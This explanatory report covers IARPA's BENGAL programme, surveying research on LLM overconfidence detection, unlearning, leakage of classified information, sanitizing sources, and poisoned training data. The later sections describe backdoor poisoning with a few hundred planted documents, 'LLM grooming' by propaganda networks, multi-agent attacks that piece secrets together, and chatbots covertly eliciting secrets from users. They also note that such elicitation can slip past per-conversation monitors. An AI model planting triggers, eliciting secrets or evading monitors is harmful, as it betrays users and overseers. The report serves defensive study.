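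Researchers can also look for confident errors using a model's internal activity. Sarfati and colleagues, who work at the AI companies Goodfire and Eternis, trained a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether a forecast will prove correct, and applied it to Eternis's own forecasting model. When the model's stated confidence was 93 percent, it was right 70 percent of the time, and when its stated confidence was 75 percent, it was right 44 percent of the time. The probe cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.044.

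However, the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.756 against 0.758 for stated confidence. It mostly corrected the stated confidence levels, and a table converting "93 percent" to "70 percent" might do that nearly as well. Probes helped more with GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, where AUC rose from 0.691 to 0.783. Probes require access to the model's internal activity, and BENGAL teams would have to justify that access.

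Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal overconfidence either, because a forecast can depend on a news article without the reasoning making that clear. Sarfati and colleagues removed articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than 5 points, and in 23 percent of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation.

### The shape of uncertainty during reasoning

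*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) also studies trajectories, but over the steps of a model's reasoning instead of over temperature. Zhao gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 300 grade-school math problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five ways of finishing the solution and calculated the entropy of the final answers.

The model was right in 68.8 percent of the 221 solutions where entropy never rose from one step to the next by more than a tiny tolerance, and in 46.8 percent of the other 79. Similar gaps appeared with a Mistral model (72.3 against 37.6 percent) and on 500 harder problems (63.7 against 30.4 percent). The total fall in entropy didn't predict accuracy, perhaps because a model can also settle quickly on a wrong answer.

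The size of the effect is less certain. Three further runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points, well below the original 22. On the full set of 1,319 grade-school problems, the gap was 11.5 points, but overall accuracy was about 90 percent, compared with 63 percent in the first sample. That difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance, so the runs probably differed in more than the number of problems.

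The signal also misses many confident errors. Of the 221 solutions with steadily falling entropy, 69 were wrong. Zhao presents it as a way to choose which answers to check, using about an eighth of the computation needed to sample 40 complete solutions. Software can easily compare the short answers to math problems, but not assessments of why a general resigned, so intelligence work would need a good way to group answers by meaning at every step.

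### Combining several detectors

No single score works best everywhere. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested four scores on four LLMs. Each score is based on how similar a model's repeated answers are. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, lexical similarity, which counts shared wording, detected 73 percent of the bad cases for DeepSeek-v2-Lite on questions about a passage, the best result of the four. On trivia questions it detected 45 percent, the worst result, while semantic entropy detected 87 percent.

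Their solution is to combine the scores with a method from statistics called multiple testing. The software first collects questions that the model answers reliably. For a new question, it calculates how unusual each score would be among them:

q = (1 + number of reliable questions with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of reliable questions)

If 19 of 1,000 reliable questions have a score at least as high, q is 20/1,001, or about 2 percent. The software ranks the four q values, compares each with a limit that depends on its rank, and flags the question if any value is below its limit. The limits are stricter than they would be for one score because four tests give four chances of a false alarm.

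The combined detector caught 57 to 71 percent of bad cases on the passage questions and 82 to 91 percent on trivia. It was best in only three of the eight combinations of model and dataset but never far behind, which is useful to an agency that can't predict what analysts will ask. In theory, the method also guarantees a limit on false alarms. In the experiments, though, the final threshold was set by trial, and there were fewer reliable questions than a strong guarantee requires.

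The test probably overstates how well the four scores would find consistent errors. It counted a question as reliable only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference answer. A question with 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones counted as a hallucination, which the scores can detect because the answers vary. All four scores depend on agreement between answers, so combining them doesn't remove their weakness on consistent errors.

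Two of the three researchers are at the University of Illinois, but they credit the National Science Foundation for support. By contrast, Dugan and colleagues name BENGAL and give its contract number in their work on detecting AI-written text.

### Guarantees on factuality

Conformal factuality aims for a stronger guarantee, such as that 90 percent of answers will contain no false claims. It checks the claims in an answer against documents and removes the doubtful ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

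The software splits each answer into separate claims, and a scorer rates how well the reference text supports each one. To choose a cutoff, it uses practice questions for which people or another model have already labeled the claims true or false. For each practice question, it finds the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. With 99 practice questions and a 90 percent target, it sorts these cutoffs and uses the 90th. If new questions resemble the practice ones, then

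P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 90 percent

The promise covers the whole answer, so one false claim counts as a failure. It is also an average over many questions, so it could hold overall even if answers about one country failed far more often.

An answer with no claims left counts as fully factual. When Chen and colleagues set high targets, the filter often left answers empty or too thin to be useful, which is also a problem with strict grounding. They therefore propose also measuring how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

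The guarantee also failed when new questions differed from the practice ones or when the researchers added distracting material. Intelligence agencies would face both problems. They could calibrate a filter on reports about last year's war, but they need it most when a new war starts. The researchers also assumed that retrieval always found a text sufficient to answer the question, which an agency can't assume when the question is about a secret weapons program.

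More encouragingly, small models that check whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as LLMs asked to rate their confidence in the claim, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. An agency could therefore probably run such a check on every summary, even without relying on the guarantee.

### From scores to an analyst's words

An analyst can't put an entropy of 1.49 bits in an assessment, because ICD 203 requires a likelihood and entropy isn't one. If five of a model's ten answers are that a reactor restarted in March, the chance that it did isn't necessarily 50 percent, because the model might be missing the only relevant report.

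A stated probability is easier to convert into an ICD 203 term, but poor calibration can lead to the wrong one. ICD 203 uses "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent, "likely" for 55 to 80 and "unlikely" for 20 to 45. When Eternis's model stated 93 percent, it was right 70 percent of the time, so an analyst who wrote "very likely" should have written "likely". When it stated 75 percent, it was right only 44 percent of the time, so "likely" should have been "unlikely". Round numbers cause a smaller problem, since 80 percent is on the border between "likely" and "very likely".

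Letting the model choose its own words for uncertainty may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that LLMs are consistent but miscalibrated when they describe likelihood and uncertainty in ordinary language. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that hedging without grounds was about twice as dense in LLM text as in text by human experts or nonexperts. A model's "may" or "possibly" could therefore be a habit of style, in which case an analyst who copied it would be reporting doubt that had no basis.

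Even an accurate score helps only if people respond to it sensibly. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) points in its title to the danger that a model's confidence can strengthen its user's mistakes. It cites a 2024 paper by Jingshu Li and three colleagues, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, whose title suggests that too little confidence also does harm. Analysts may accept bad answers from an overconfident model and reject good ones from an underconfident model.

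A detector that misses confident errors could also change which answers analysts check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong, 12 of them inconsistently and 8 consistently. A detector flags only the 12. An analyst who previously checked nothing and now checks the flagged answers is left with 8 errors instead of 20. But an analyst who used to check every answer and now checks only the flagged ones lets through 8 errors that careful checking might have caught. CEDAR could find out which effect is larger by having analysts work with and without its software and counting the errors left in their reports.

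## Keeping sensitive information from leaking

BENGAL's third topic is how to let people with different clearances use the same LLM without revealing secrets to the wrong ones. Suppose an agency has a source inside a foreign shipyard. If the LLM gives a junior analyst the source's name, the name may spread, and the country's security service may arrest the source. But if the LLM withholds everything that came from the shipyard, the analyst may report that a new submarine is on schedule when a colleague in another office knows it is six months late.

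McKinnon told bidders that disclosing sensitive information can gravely threaten national security, but so can restrictions that stop agencies from working together or sharing critical information in time. According to the slides, LLMs "do not allow failproof sharing" of information across levels of sensitivity.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm officials could reasonably expect from a disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Information about intelligence sources and methods can be classified. But officials must choose the lower level when they have significant doubt about which one applies.

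### Four ways to prevent a leak

An agency can act on the documents, on who gets to use them, on the model or on the model's answers.

| Method | What it changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizing | The document, before anyone shares it | It may leave clues or remove details that readers need |
| Access control | Which documents and models a person can use | It can't separate documents once a model has trained on them |
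| Unlearning | The model's weights | If it works, it removes the information for everyone |
| Output filtering | The answer, before the user sees it | The information stays in the model |

Access control works well with retrieval, where the software checks which documents an analyst may read and searches only those. Access control doesn't work inside a trained model, because training mixes what the model learns from all its documents into one set of weights. An agency could train a separate model for each group of readers, but the number of groups can double with each restricted collection, so ten collections could require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models.

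Relying on one model to judge what it should reveal uses fewer resources but is risky. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites an earlier study, Privacy-Checker, in which models identified sensitive content 98 percent of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

In *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)*, IARPA wrote that it was "not interested in filtering outputs" and gave no reason. One likely reason is that a filter leaves the secret in the model. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters offer little protection when users have access to the weights. A filter also has to recognize the secret however it is worded.

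But unlearning removes information for every reader, while a filter could show the shipyard source's job to the officer who runs the source and hide it from everyone else. Unlearning therefore addresses only the disclosure half of IARPA's problem, unless the agency keeps a second, complete model for people with full access.

An agency could avoid much of the need for unlearning by keeping secrets out of a model's training data and supplying them only through retrieval. This is probably the best default, but unlearning may still be needed. Under Obama's order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify a document, so an LLM trained on the public web may contain information that is still classified. Staff may also train a model on the wrong file, or officials may restrict a subject after training.

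### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should forget, and usually a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. For the shipyard, the forget set might contain questions and answers about the source, and the retain set might cover submarines, shipbuilding and the country's navy. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Developers could achieve this by retraining the model from scratch without those documents, but that costs far too much to repeat for every request.

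Most methods instead train the existing model a little more, with a different goal. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, which is the sum of −log P over the tokens of a text, where P is the probability the model gave each token. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. But loss has no upper limit. Cutting a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 raises its loss from 0.7 to 3.0, and cutting it to 0.005 raises it to 5.3. Training can therefore keep raising the loss long after the fact is gone, which damages the model's other abilities.

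Gradient difference tries to prevent this by training on the retain set at the same time. It looks for weights that minimize

L(retain set) − λ × L(forget set)

where L is the loss and λ controls how hard the method pushes the model to forget. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as answers that people disliked. It pushes the model away from them relative to a copy of the original, and the push weakens as the two grow apart.

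Task-vector methods train a copy of the model further on the unwanted material to see how the weights change, then move the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. If further training on the shipyard file raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the unlearned model gets 0.47. Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples, which it calls untraining, from removing a whole concept or behavior. IARPA's examples include both kinds, since it asked for ways to remove information derived from one sensitive document and information about one individual. Removing information about an individual is probably harder, because facts about a person may be in thousands of documents and the model may be able to work out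 others.

### A BENGAL-funded experiment with books

BENGAL partly funded at least one study of unlearning, *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Several of the researchers are at the University of Pennsylvania. The defense research agency DARPA and Schmidt Sciences also funded the work. The other experiments on leaks described below aren't known to have BENGAL funding.

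The study is about copyright rather than secrets. It tests repeated removal because courts might order a developer to remove one book from a model and later another. The researchers trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain works, and then removed the books one at a time. To test the result, they gave each model 100 tokens from a book, had it continue the text, and used Rouge, a measure of shared wording, to compare its output with the next 100 tokens of the original.

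The researchers' own method, Stable Sequential Unlearning, is a task-vector method that also trains the copy on passages with the wrong continuations and changes only the weights that the book affects most. It had the best overall balance between forgetting and general ability, though it still weakened the models' reasoning and conversation. With gradient ascent, gradient difference and plain task vectors, the models' general abilities eventually collapsed. With NPO, one of the models still copied almost as much as before.

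Instructions not to reproduce copyrighted text had little effect. MemFree, which stops a model from producing a run of words that matches a protected text, also had little effect. The MemFree result lends some support to IARPA's position on output filters, but MemFree checks only for exact matches, and a filter that compared meanings might do better.

A more worrying finding for an agency is that books already removed from a model sometimes came back when others were removed later. This happened with every unlearning method in the study. An agency would therefore have to retest earlier removals after each new one.

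Rouge also suits copyright better than secrecy. "The source works in the crane office" and "the man who schedules the cranes is our informant" share few words but reveal the same secret. Dou and colleagues left out measures based only on meaning because similar meaning isn't enough to show infringement. But a secret can leak in any wording, and their results show only that the models copied less text, which doesn't establish that they retained less of the information.

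### When forgetting is shallow

Skow and colleagues measured knowledge more directly, by comparing three versions of a model. One had trained on a set of facts, an ideal one had never seen them, and one had trained on them and then unlearned them. For each version, they calculated the likelihood p that it gave to the correct answers. The share of access left after unlearning is

R = (p_unlearned − p_ideal) / (p_trained − p_ideal)

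If p is 0.9 for the trained model, 0.1 for the ideal one and 0.3 for the unlearned one, R is 0.25, so a quarter of what the model gained from training remains.

Many of the facts were about invented authors, such as the genre one of them mainly writes in. The researchers made each model unlearn facts in one or a few languages, then tested it across 174 combinations of language and script. In one case, they used questions in Hindi written with Latin letters for the unlearning. When they then asked in Latin letters, the likelihood of the correct answer had fallen from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked in Hindi's own script, it had fallen only from 0.984 to 0.955, so a test in Latin letters alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had almost completely forgotten the answer.

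Smaller changes to the request also affected the likelihood. After unlearning in English, the likelihood of an author's name was 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when the researchers reordered it as a question.

The size of the gap depended on the method. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity, removed at least 90 percent of the access in only 18 percent of the other languages, and in its worst language an average of 75 percent remained. Gradient difference met the same 90 percent threshold in 71 percent of the languages, but it often pushed the likelihood below that of the ideal model. That could be a problem, because a reader may infer from an unnatural gap in a model's knowledge that there was something to hide. Unlearning in every language also did more damage to retained facts and to the models' writing in several languages.

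Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar pattern with their own method. After unlearning in English, a Llama model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. A model passed if a statistical test couldn't distinguish its answers from those of a model that had never seen the facts. This standard is fairly generous, since the test can also miss a difference when there is too little data. Even by this standard, theirs was the only one of seven methods to pass in English on all three models they compared. Gradient ascent failed even though it made the models useless.

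They argue that a claim that a model has forgotten something should state how hard the tests were. The easiest test repeats the original questions, a harder one changes the wording, language or medium, and the hardest is a deliberate attempt to recover the information. Passing all three would still not prove that the information is gone, because an untested method might recover it.

Facts can also return after a model has forgotten them. Ataee and Triantafillou cite earlier studies in which a little further training, even on harmless data, brought facts back, and one in which compressing the model had the same effect. Developers routinely do both, so a secret could reappear without anyone attacking the model.

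Thorough forgetting tends to damage related knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou tested a model with 8 billion parameters after RMU had removed dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from it. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts a text less well, didn't change on general text. But it rose roughly a hundredfold on text from those two fields covering knowledge the model was meant to keep. A model made to forget the shipyard source this way might be of little use to anyone who studies shipbuilding.

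### Deciding what to forget

Most unlearning research starts with a forget set, a list of what the model should forget. An agency might start with only a request, such as "remove everything about the shipyard source." In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) used hit songs and books to study how to turn such requests into forget sets.

The texts had spread surprisingly far. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents in one training collection, and online examples included a computer program and a restaurant review. The researchers used keyword search to find material for the forget set, the data a model is meant to unlearn, and applied an unlearning method. Across six models, this reduced the number of passages a model could reproduce by an average of 21 percent for the works they wanted to remove and 23 percent for the works they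 wanted to keep. Building the forget set from the exact test passages nearly eliminated the unwanted passages but also suppressed many others.

A secret should leave traces in fewer documents than a hit song does. But some of those traces may be in budgets, travel records and cables that never mention the source, and a keyword search won't find those documents.

### Harmless facts that add up

Deleting every mention of a secret doesn't help if a reader can work it out from what is left. As an invented example, suppose a country has 1,000 sites where it could have hidden a missile factory. An LLM reveals that the factory is close to a port, that it gets its power from a certain dam, and that its workers live in a town with a new hospital. Each fact fits one site in ten. If the facts are independent, so that each fits a tenth of whatever sites the others leave, the number of candidates falls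 from 1,000 to 100, then to 10, then to 1:

1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1

No single fact is secret, but whichever one comes last is dangerous because it leaves only one possible site. In practice, facts usually overlap. If most sites near the port also use the dam, learning that the site uses the dam rules out few of them, and more than one candidate will remain. However, a foreign service with satellite images might start with 20 candidates and need only one or two facts to identify the site.

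A limit on each answer doesn't solve the problem. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that when several LLM agents pass work along a chain, each can stay within its own limit while the system leaks much more. In the example, each of the three facts supplies about 3.3 bits of information about the location (log₂ 10), so a rule that allowed 4 bits per answer would approve all three, even though together they supply the roughly 10 bits needed to pick one site out of 1,000. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, finds that controls that check one step at a time address this kind of leak least.

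The same idea has been known in US secrecy law for decades as the "mosaic theory". It comes up mostly in cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the CIA had refused to reveal which institutions some of its researchers belonged to. The Department of Justice argued that the agency had to withhold even "apparently innocuous information" if a hostile intelligence service could use it to infer a source's identity, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. The Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA* (2022) describes a more recent case in which an appeals court compared such details to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

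Hardly anyone disputes that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, but Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, notes that people usually offer the theory as an argument rather than as a description. It is hard to refute as an argument for secrecy because an agency can always imagine a secret that one more fact would reveal. David Pozen, who traced the theory's history in the Yale Law Journal in 2005, found that agencies asserted it more aggressively after the September 11 attacks. IARPA asked for methods to identify when harmless facts can reveal a specific secret. Such methods could make these claims easier to test, since an agency would have to show how much a given fact narrows the possibilities.

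Obama's order applies the idea to classification. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that the items don't reveal individually. An LLM that summarized 50 unclassified reports could therefore write a paragraph that meets the standard. Under the order, employees who write something they believe should be classified, but who lack the authority to classify it, must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An LLM could write such paragraphs much faster than officials could review them.

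### Is the user closing in on a secret?

IARPA also asked for a way to estimate, from a user's series of questions, the probability that the user is trying to get a particular secret. This depends on the user's intent, which is different from how close the answers have brought the user to the secret.

Closeness is easier to estimate. In the factory example, software could calculate that two answers have raised the user's chance of guessing the site from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, and then withhold the third. This requires access to the secret and an assumption about what the user already knew. Withholding an answer can also reveal the secret. If the system answers questions about 999 sites and refuses to discuss one, the user can tell which site is the secret one.

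To judge intent, software could use Bayes's rule. It would start with the odds that a user is after the secret and multiply them for each question the user asks. The multiplier is the probability that someone who wants the secret would ask the question, divided by the probability that someone who doesn't would ask it. If one user in 1,000 wants the factory's location and each of the three questions has a multiplier of 10, the odds rise from 1:999 to 1,000:999, a probability of about 50 percent. But an honest analyst writing about the missile program might ask all three questions too. The true multipliers could then be close to 1, and the questions would be almost no evidence of intent.

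As with other rare problems, most warnings would probably be false. If 10 of a system's 10,000 users were collecting secrets improperly, software that caught 9 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 100 honest people. An analyst under investigation could lose access to important work. Others might respond by asking narrower questions, which would weaken their analysis. A gentler system would send the user to an official who can approve the answer, without treating the question as evidence of spying.

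Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, ran experiments close to what IARPA had in mind. They split data among several LLM agents so that no single agent could reveal a secret. For instance, one agent matched customer numbers with names, another matched them with purchases, and a third held insurance claims. An attacking model that questioned all of them could work out that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so the results are close to a worst case.

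The researchers compared three defenses. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step before it answered. In another, each agent also guessed what the questioner knew and wanted. In the last, the agents pooled their records of questions and answers, then voted on whether to answer, and a single vote against was enough to block the answer.

| Defense | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
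|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31–39% for two of three models | 64–76% |
| Guessing the questioner's aim | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Pooling records and voting | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Pooling did best overall, which makes sense because the danger was in the whole series of questions. But to use it, an intelligence agency's offices would have to share logs of their analysts' questions, and those logs would be valuable to a spy. The test also used a balanced mix of harmful and harmless tasks. Nearly all of an agency's tasks would be harmless, so the harmless tasks that a defense spoils would matter much more there than in the test.

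### When the model asks the questions

IARPA also wanted to detect when an LLM prompts its user to reveal secrets. In IARPA's announcement, McKinnon warned that LLMs may conceal "elicitation of sensitive information".

An officer might ask a commercial chatbot to improve a packing list. The chatbot might then ask about the climate, the length of the trip and whether the group will carry radios. Each question helps with the packing, but together the answers describe a military deployment. Software could compare the chatbot's questions with what the task requires, allowing a question about the weather but rejecting one about the commander's name.

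A designer could get around this by keeping every question relevant and spreading the questions over hundreds of users at the same base. Software that monitors one conversation at a time would find nothing odd, but the company running the chatbot could combine the answers. Users also reveal information through their own questions, even if the model asks nothing. An analyst who sends ten questions about one shipyard has shown the company which shipyard matters. Running the model on the agency's own computers can keep those questions from the company, which a detector can't do.

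### Removing a source from a document

Sanitizing a report could let more people read it without exposing where it came from. IARPA wanted tools that remove a specified secret, such as a source or a method of collection, along with any other details that would let someone infer it. The tools also had to preserve the document's meaning.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a report reads, "An engineer who attended the shipyard's planning meeting on 4 March said the submarine's launch has slipped to September." Six people attended, and only one was an engineer. Deleting "engineer" leaves six suspects. Deleting the meeting as well leaves everyone who knew about the delay, but if only those six knew, any wording that still reports the delay reveals that the source was one of them. The agency has to make the report vaguer, limit who reads it or accept the risk.

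*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) describes a method in which a model receives a text and a list of personal details that a reader could infer about its author, then rewrites the text to block those inferences. The model may make a detail more general but may not invent one. "My husband and I" can become "my partner and I", but not "my wife and I". This is a good rule for intelligence reports, since a false detail would mislead the reader. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), which evaluates methods of sanitizing text, includes a version in which a model guesses a chatbot user's age, occupation, location and other traits. The model gives three guesses for each trait and rates its certainty from 1 to 5.

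Generalizing a source's description can remove information that matters under the IC's sourcing rules. Calling the source "a person with knowledge of the shipyard" protects the engineer but hides that the source was in the room. A sanitizing tool would at least need to record each change it made to a source's description. Obama's order suggests a simpler approach when only a small part of a document is classified. Officials should put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that cleared readers lose no information.

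IARPA also specified that a tool must remove the sensitive information "verifiably", which is a very demanding standard. If a model fails to guess the source, that shows only that one model failed with one set of instructions. To verify removal, a team would have to list the possible sources, state what an adversary already knows, and show that the document barely changes the adversary's suspicions. For each possible source i, that means

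P(i is the source | document and background) ≈ P(i is the source | background)

If an adversary equally suspects the six people at the meeting of being the source, each has a probability of about 17 percent. If the technical vocabulary in the sanitized report raises the engineer's probability to 50 percent, the sanitizing has failed.

An agency can check removal against any background knowledge it thinks of, but it doesn't know everything a foreign service has on file. It would also have to check the report together with others already in circulation, and check again whenever it releases a new one. A team could therefore reasonably claim to have verified removal against a stated adversary, but not against everyone.

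### Testing without real secrets

Since BENGAL teams can't use classified data, IARPA told them to simulate a setting where a system stores sensitive information that only some users may see. McKinnon also required teams to remove personally identifiable information from their datasets, so a team that wants to make a model forget a person will probably have to use a fictional person.

Invented secrets are useful for testing because researchers know exactly what the secret is, other teams can repeat the test, and a leak harms nobody. But Lizzo and Heck warn that a model may store fictional facts from a short final round of training differently from real information learned during its main training. An unlearning method that works well on facts about an invented engineer could therefore work poorly on facts about a real one, whose details appear in years of documents.

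Another weakness is that a simulated adversary may know less than a real one. In a test with tables of invented customers, the researchers decide what the attacker knows, but a foreign intelligence service may have decades of files, its own sources and years to work on the problem. The researchers also decide in advance what counts as sensitive, while officials may disagree about whether a fact needs protection. The rate of false warnings depends on how often real analysts would ask innocent questions that look suspicious, which simulations can't measure.

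Declassified documents would make a better test of sanitizing. Agencies sometimes release a document with passages blacked out and publish the full text years later. A team could give an LLM the earlier version and see whether it can infer the missing passages, provided the model was trained before the full text came out. An agency could also run a finished BENGAL tool on its own classified files, although it might not be able to publish the results.

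## Working with unreliable and poisoned sources

BENGAL's fourth topic is how to use sources that are wrong, slanted or deliberately deceptive. In *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)*, IARPA was most interested in sources whose text is used to train LLMs, and in unfolding situations where analysts have little other information. Of the research below, only the University of Pennsylvania's work on detecting AI-written text is known to have BENGAL funding.

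### Four kinds of bad source

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether rebels have captured an airfield. They haven't, but four sources report that they have:

| Source | Why it is wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source that errs | A farmer mistakes an army patrol for rebels | Another witness |
| Slanted source | A pro-rebel newspaper prints the rebels' claim and leaves out the army's denial | Reporting from the other side |
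| Deliberate deceiver | A rebel officer knows that the attack failed and lies about it | Evidence the officer can't control, such as satellite images |
| Content planted to alter a model | A website publishes the claim for AI systems to collect | Finding out where the model got the claim |

A source's record helps the analyst judge the farmer and the newspaper, but it helps much less with the officer, who may have sent 20 true reports so that the analyst would believe a false one. The newspaper can even be more useful than a neutral one. If it reports a rebel defeat, the analyst has good reason to believe the report, because the newspaper supports the rebels.

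The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic the group calls "LLM grooming".

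Planted text can reach a model through its training data or through the documents it retrieves. Training changes the model's weights, so a planted falsehood can last as long as the model does and appear in answers without a citation. A retrieved page can affect an answer as soon as a search engine finds it, but the answer can cite the page, and an agency can delete the page from its own collection. Research on unlearning shows that removing a falsehood from a trained model is much harder.

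### Planting in training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of planted documents regardless of the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. In the study's models, which ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden trigger of the kind TrojAI's detectors are designed to find, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

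The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use for propaganda. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether this behavior would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a planted behavior can survive clean post-training, and does so more often in larger models.

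A propagandist might prefer to change what a model tells everyone, without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied this using comments on public web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They estimated that about 0.13 percent of the pages in a large web crawl could carry a planted comment into a training collection, which is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to the collection they studied.

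They also trained models on planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favored company in 71.5 percent of test cases, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After post-training, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent, so most of the effect disappeared. More of the effect remained in the smallest model.

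The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. This may be because ordinary post-training affects a model's general preferences but contains no examples of a secret trigger, so nothing corrects the triggered behavior. The studies also used different models and doses, and even the 4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues tested is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

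State media can have a similar effect without being aimed at models. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training collection, matched media that the Chinese state coordinates. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. They then trained an existing 13-billion-parameter model further on 6,400 such documents. When they asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese, its answers were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of cases. If the documents had made no difference, the expected share would be about 50 percent.

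Developers can leave such text out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. The paper argues that Russian text on some subjects mostly reflects one official view because the law suppresses the others. Excluding this text is reasonable for a public chatbot, but an intelligence agency may want a model trained on enough Kremlin propaganda to recognize it.

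An agency also cannot judge a model's resistance to disinformation by the country it was made for. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When prompted in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

### How often chatbots repeat state propaganda

Most public measurements come from audits of commercial chatbots that can search the web. An outsider often can't tell whether a false answer came from the model's training or from a page it retrieved, so the audits mostly measure both together.

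In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, and 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to figures quoted by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The researchers attributed the references to gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation.

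These gaps are called data voids. If a false story is about an obscure event, the only pages that mention it may be the ones spreading it. Lawfare, a national-security publication, describes how fringe outlets can repeat a narrative in the same distinctive terms, and AI systems then find and summarize their coverage. A search can therefore return only propaganda, even if nobody has tried to manipulate the model.

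The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between a third and 5 percent. An audit that asks about rumors that reliable outlets have ignored will find more failures than one that asks about famous rumors with many fact-checks. This matters because intelligence analysts often ask about places and people that get little reliable coverage.

More recent tests of the main chatbots in English are fairly encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left the narratives unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. When Anthropic's Claude failed, it cited state-aligned sites more often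 than when it succeeded. Those sites may have caused the failures, or the harder questions may have had fewer good sources.

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims for NewsGuard. The chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. On claims about Taiwan, the Mandarin figure was 38 percent. Lin and Blachez think this is because international media report little local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media dominate the results.

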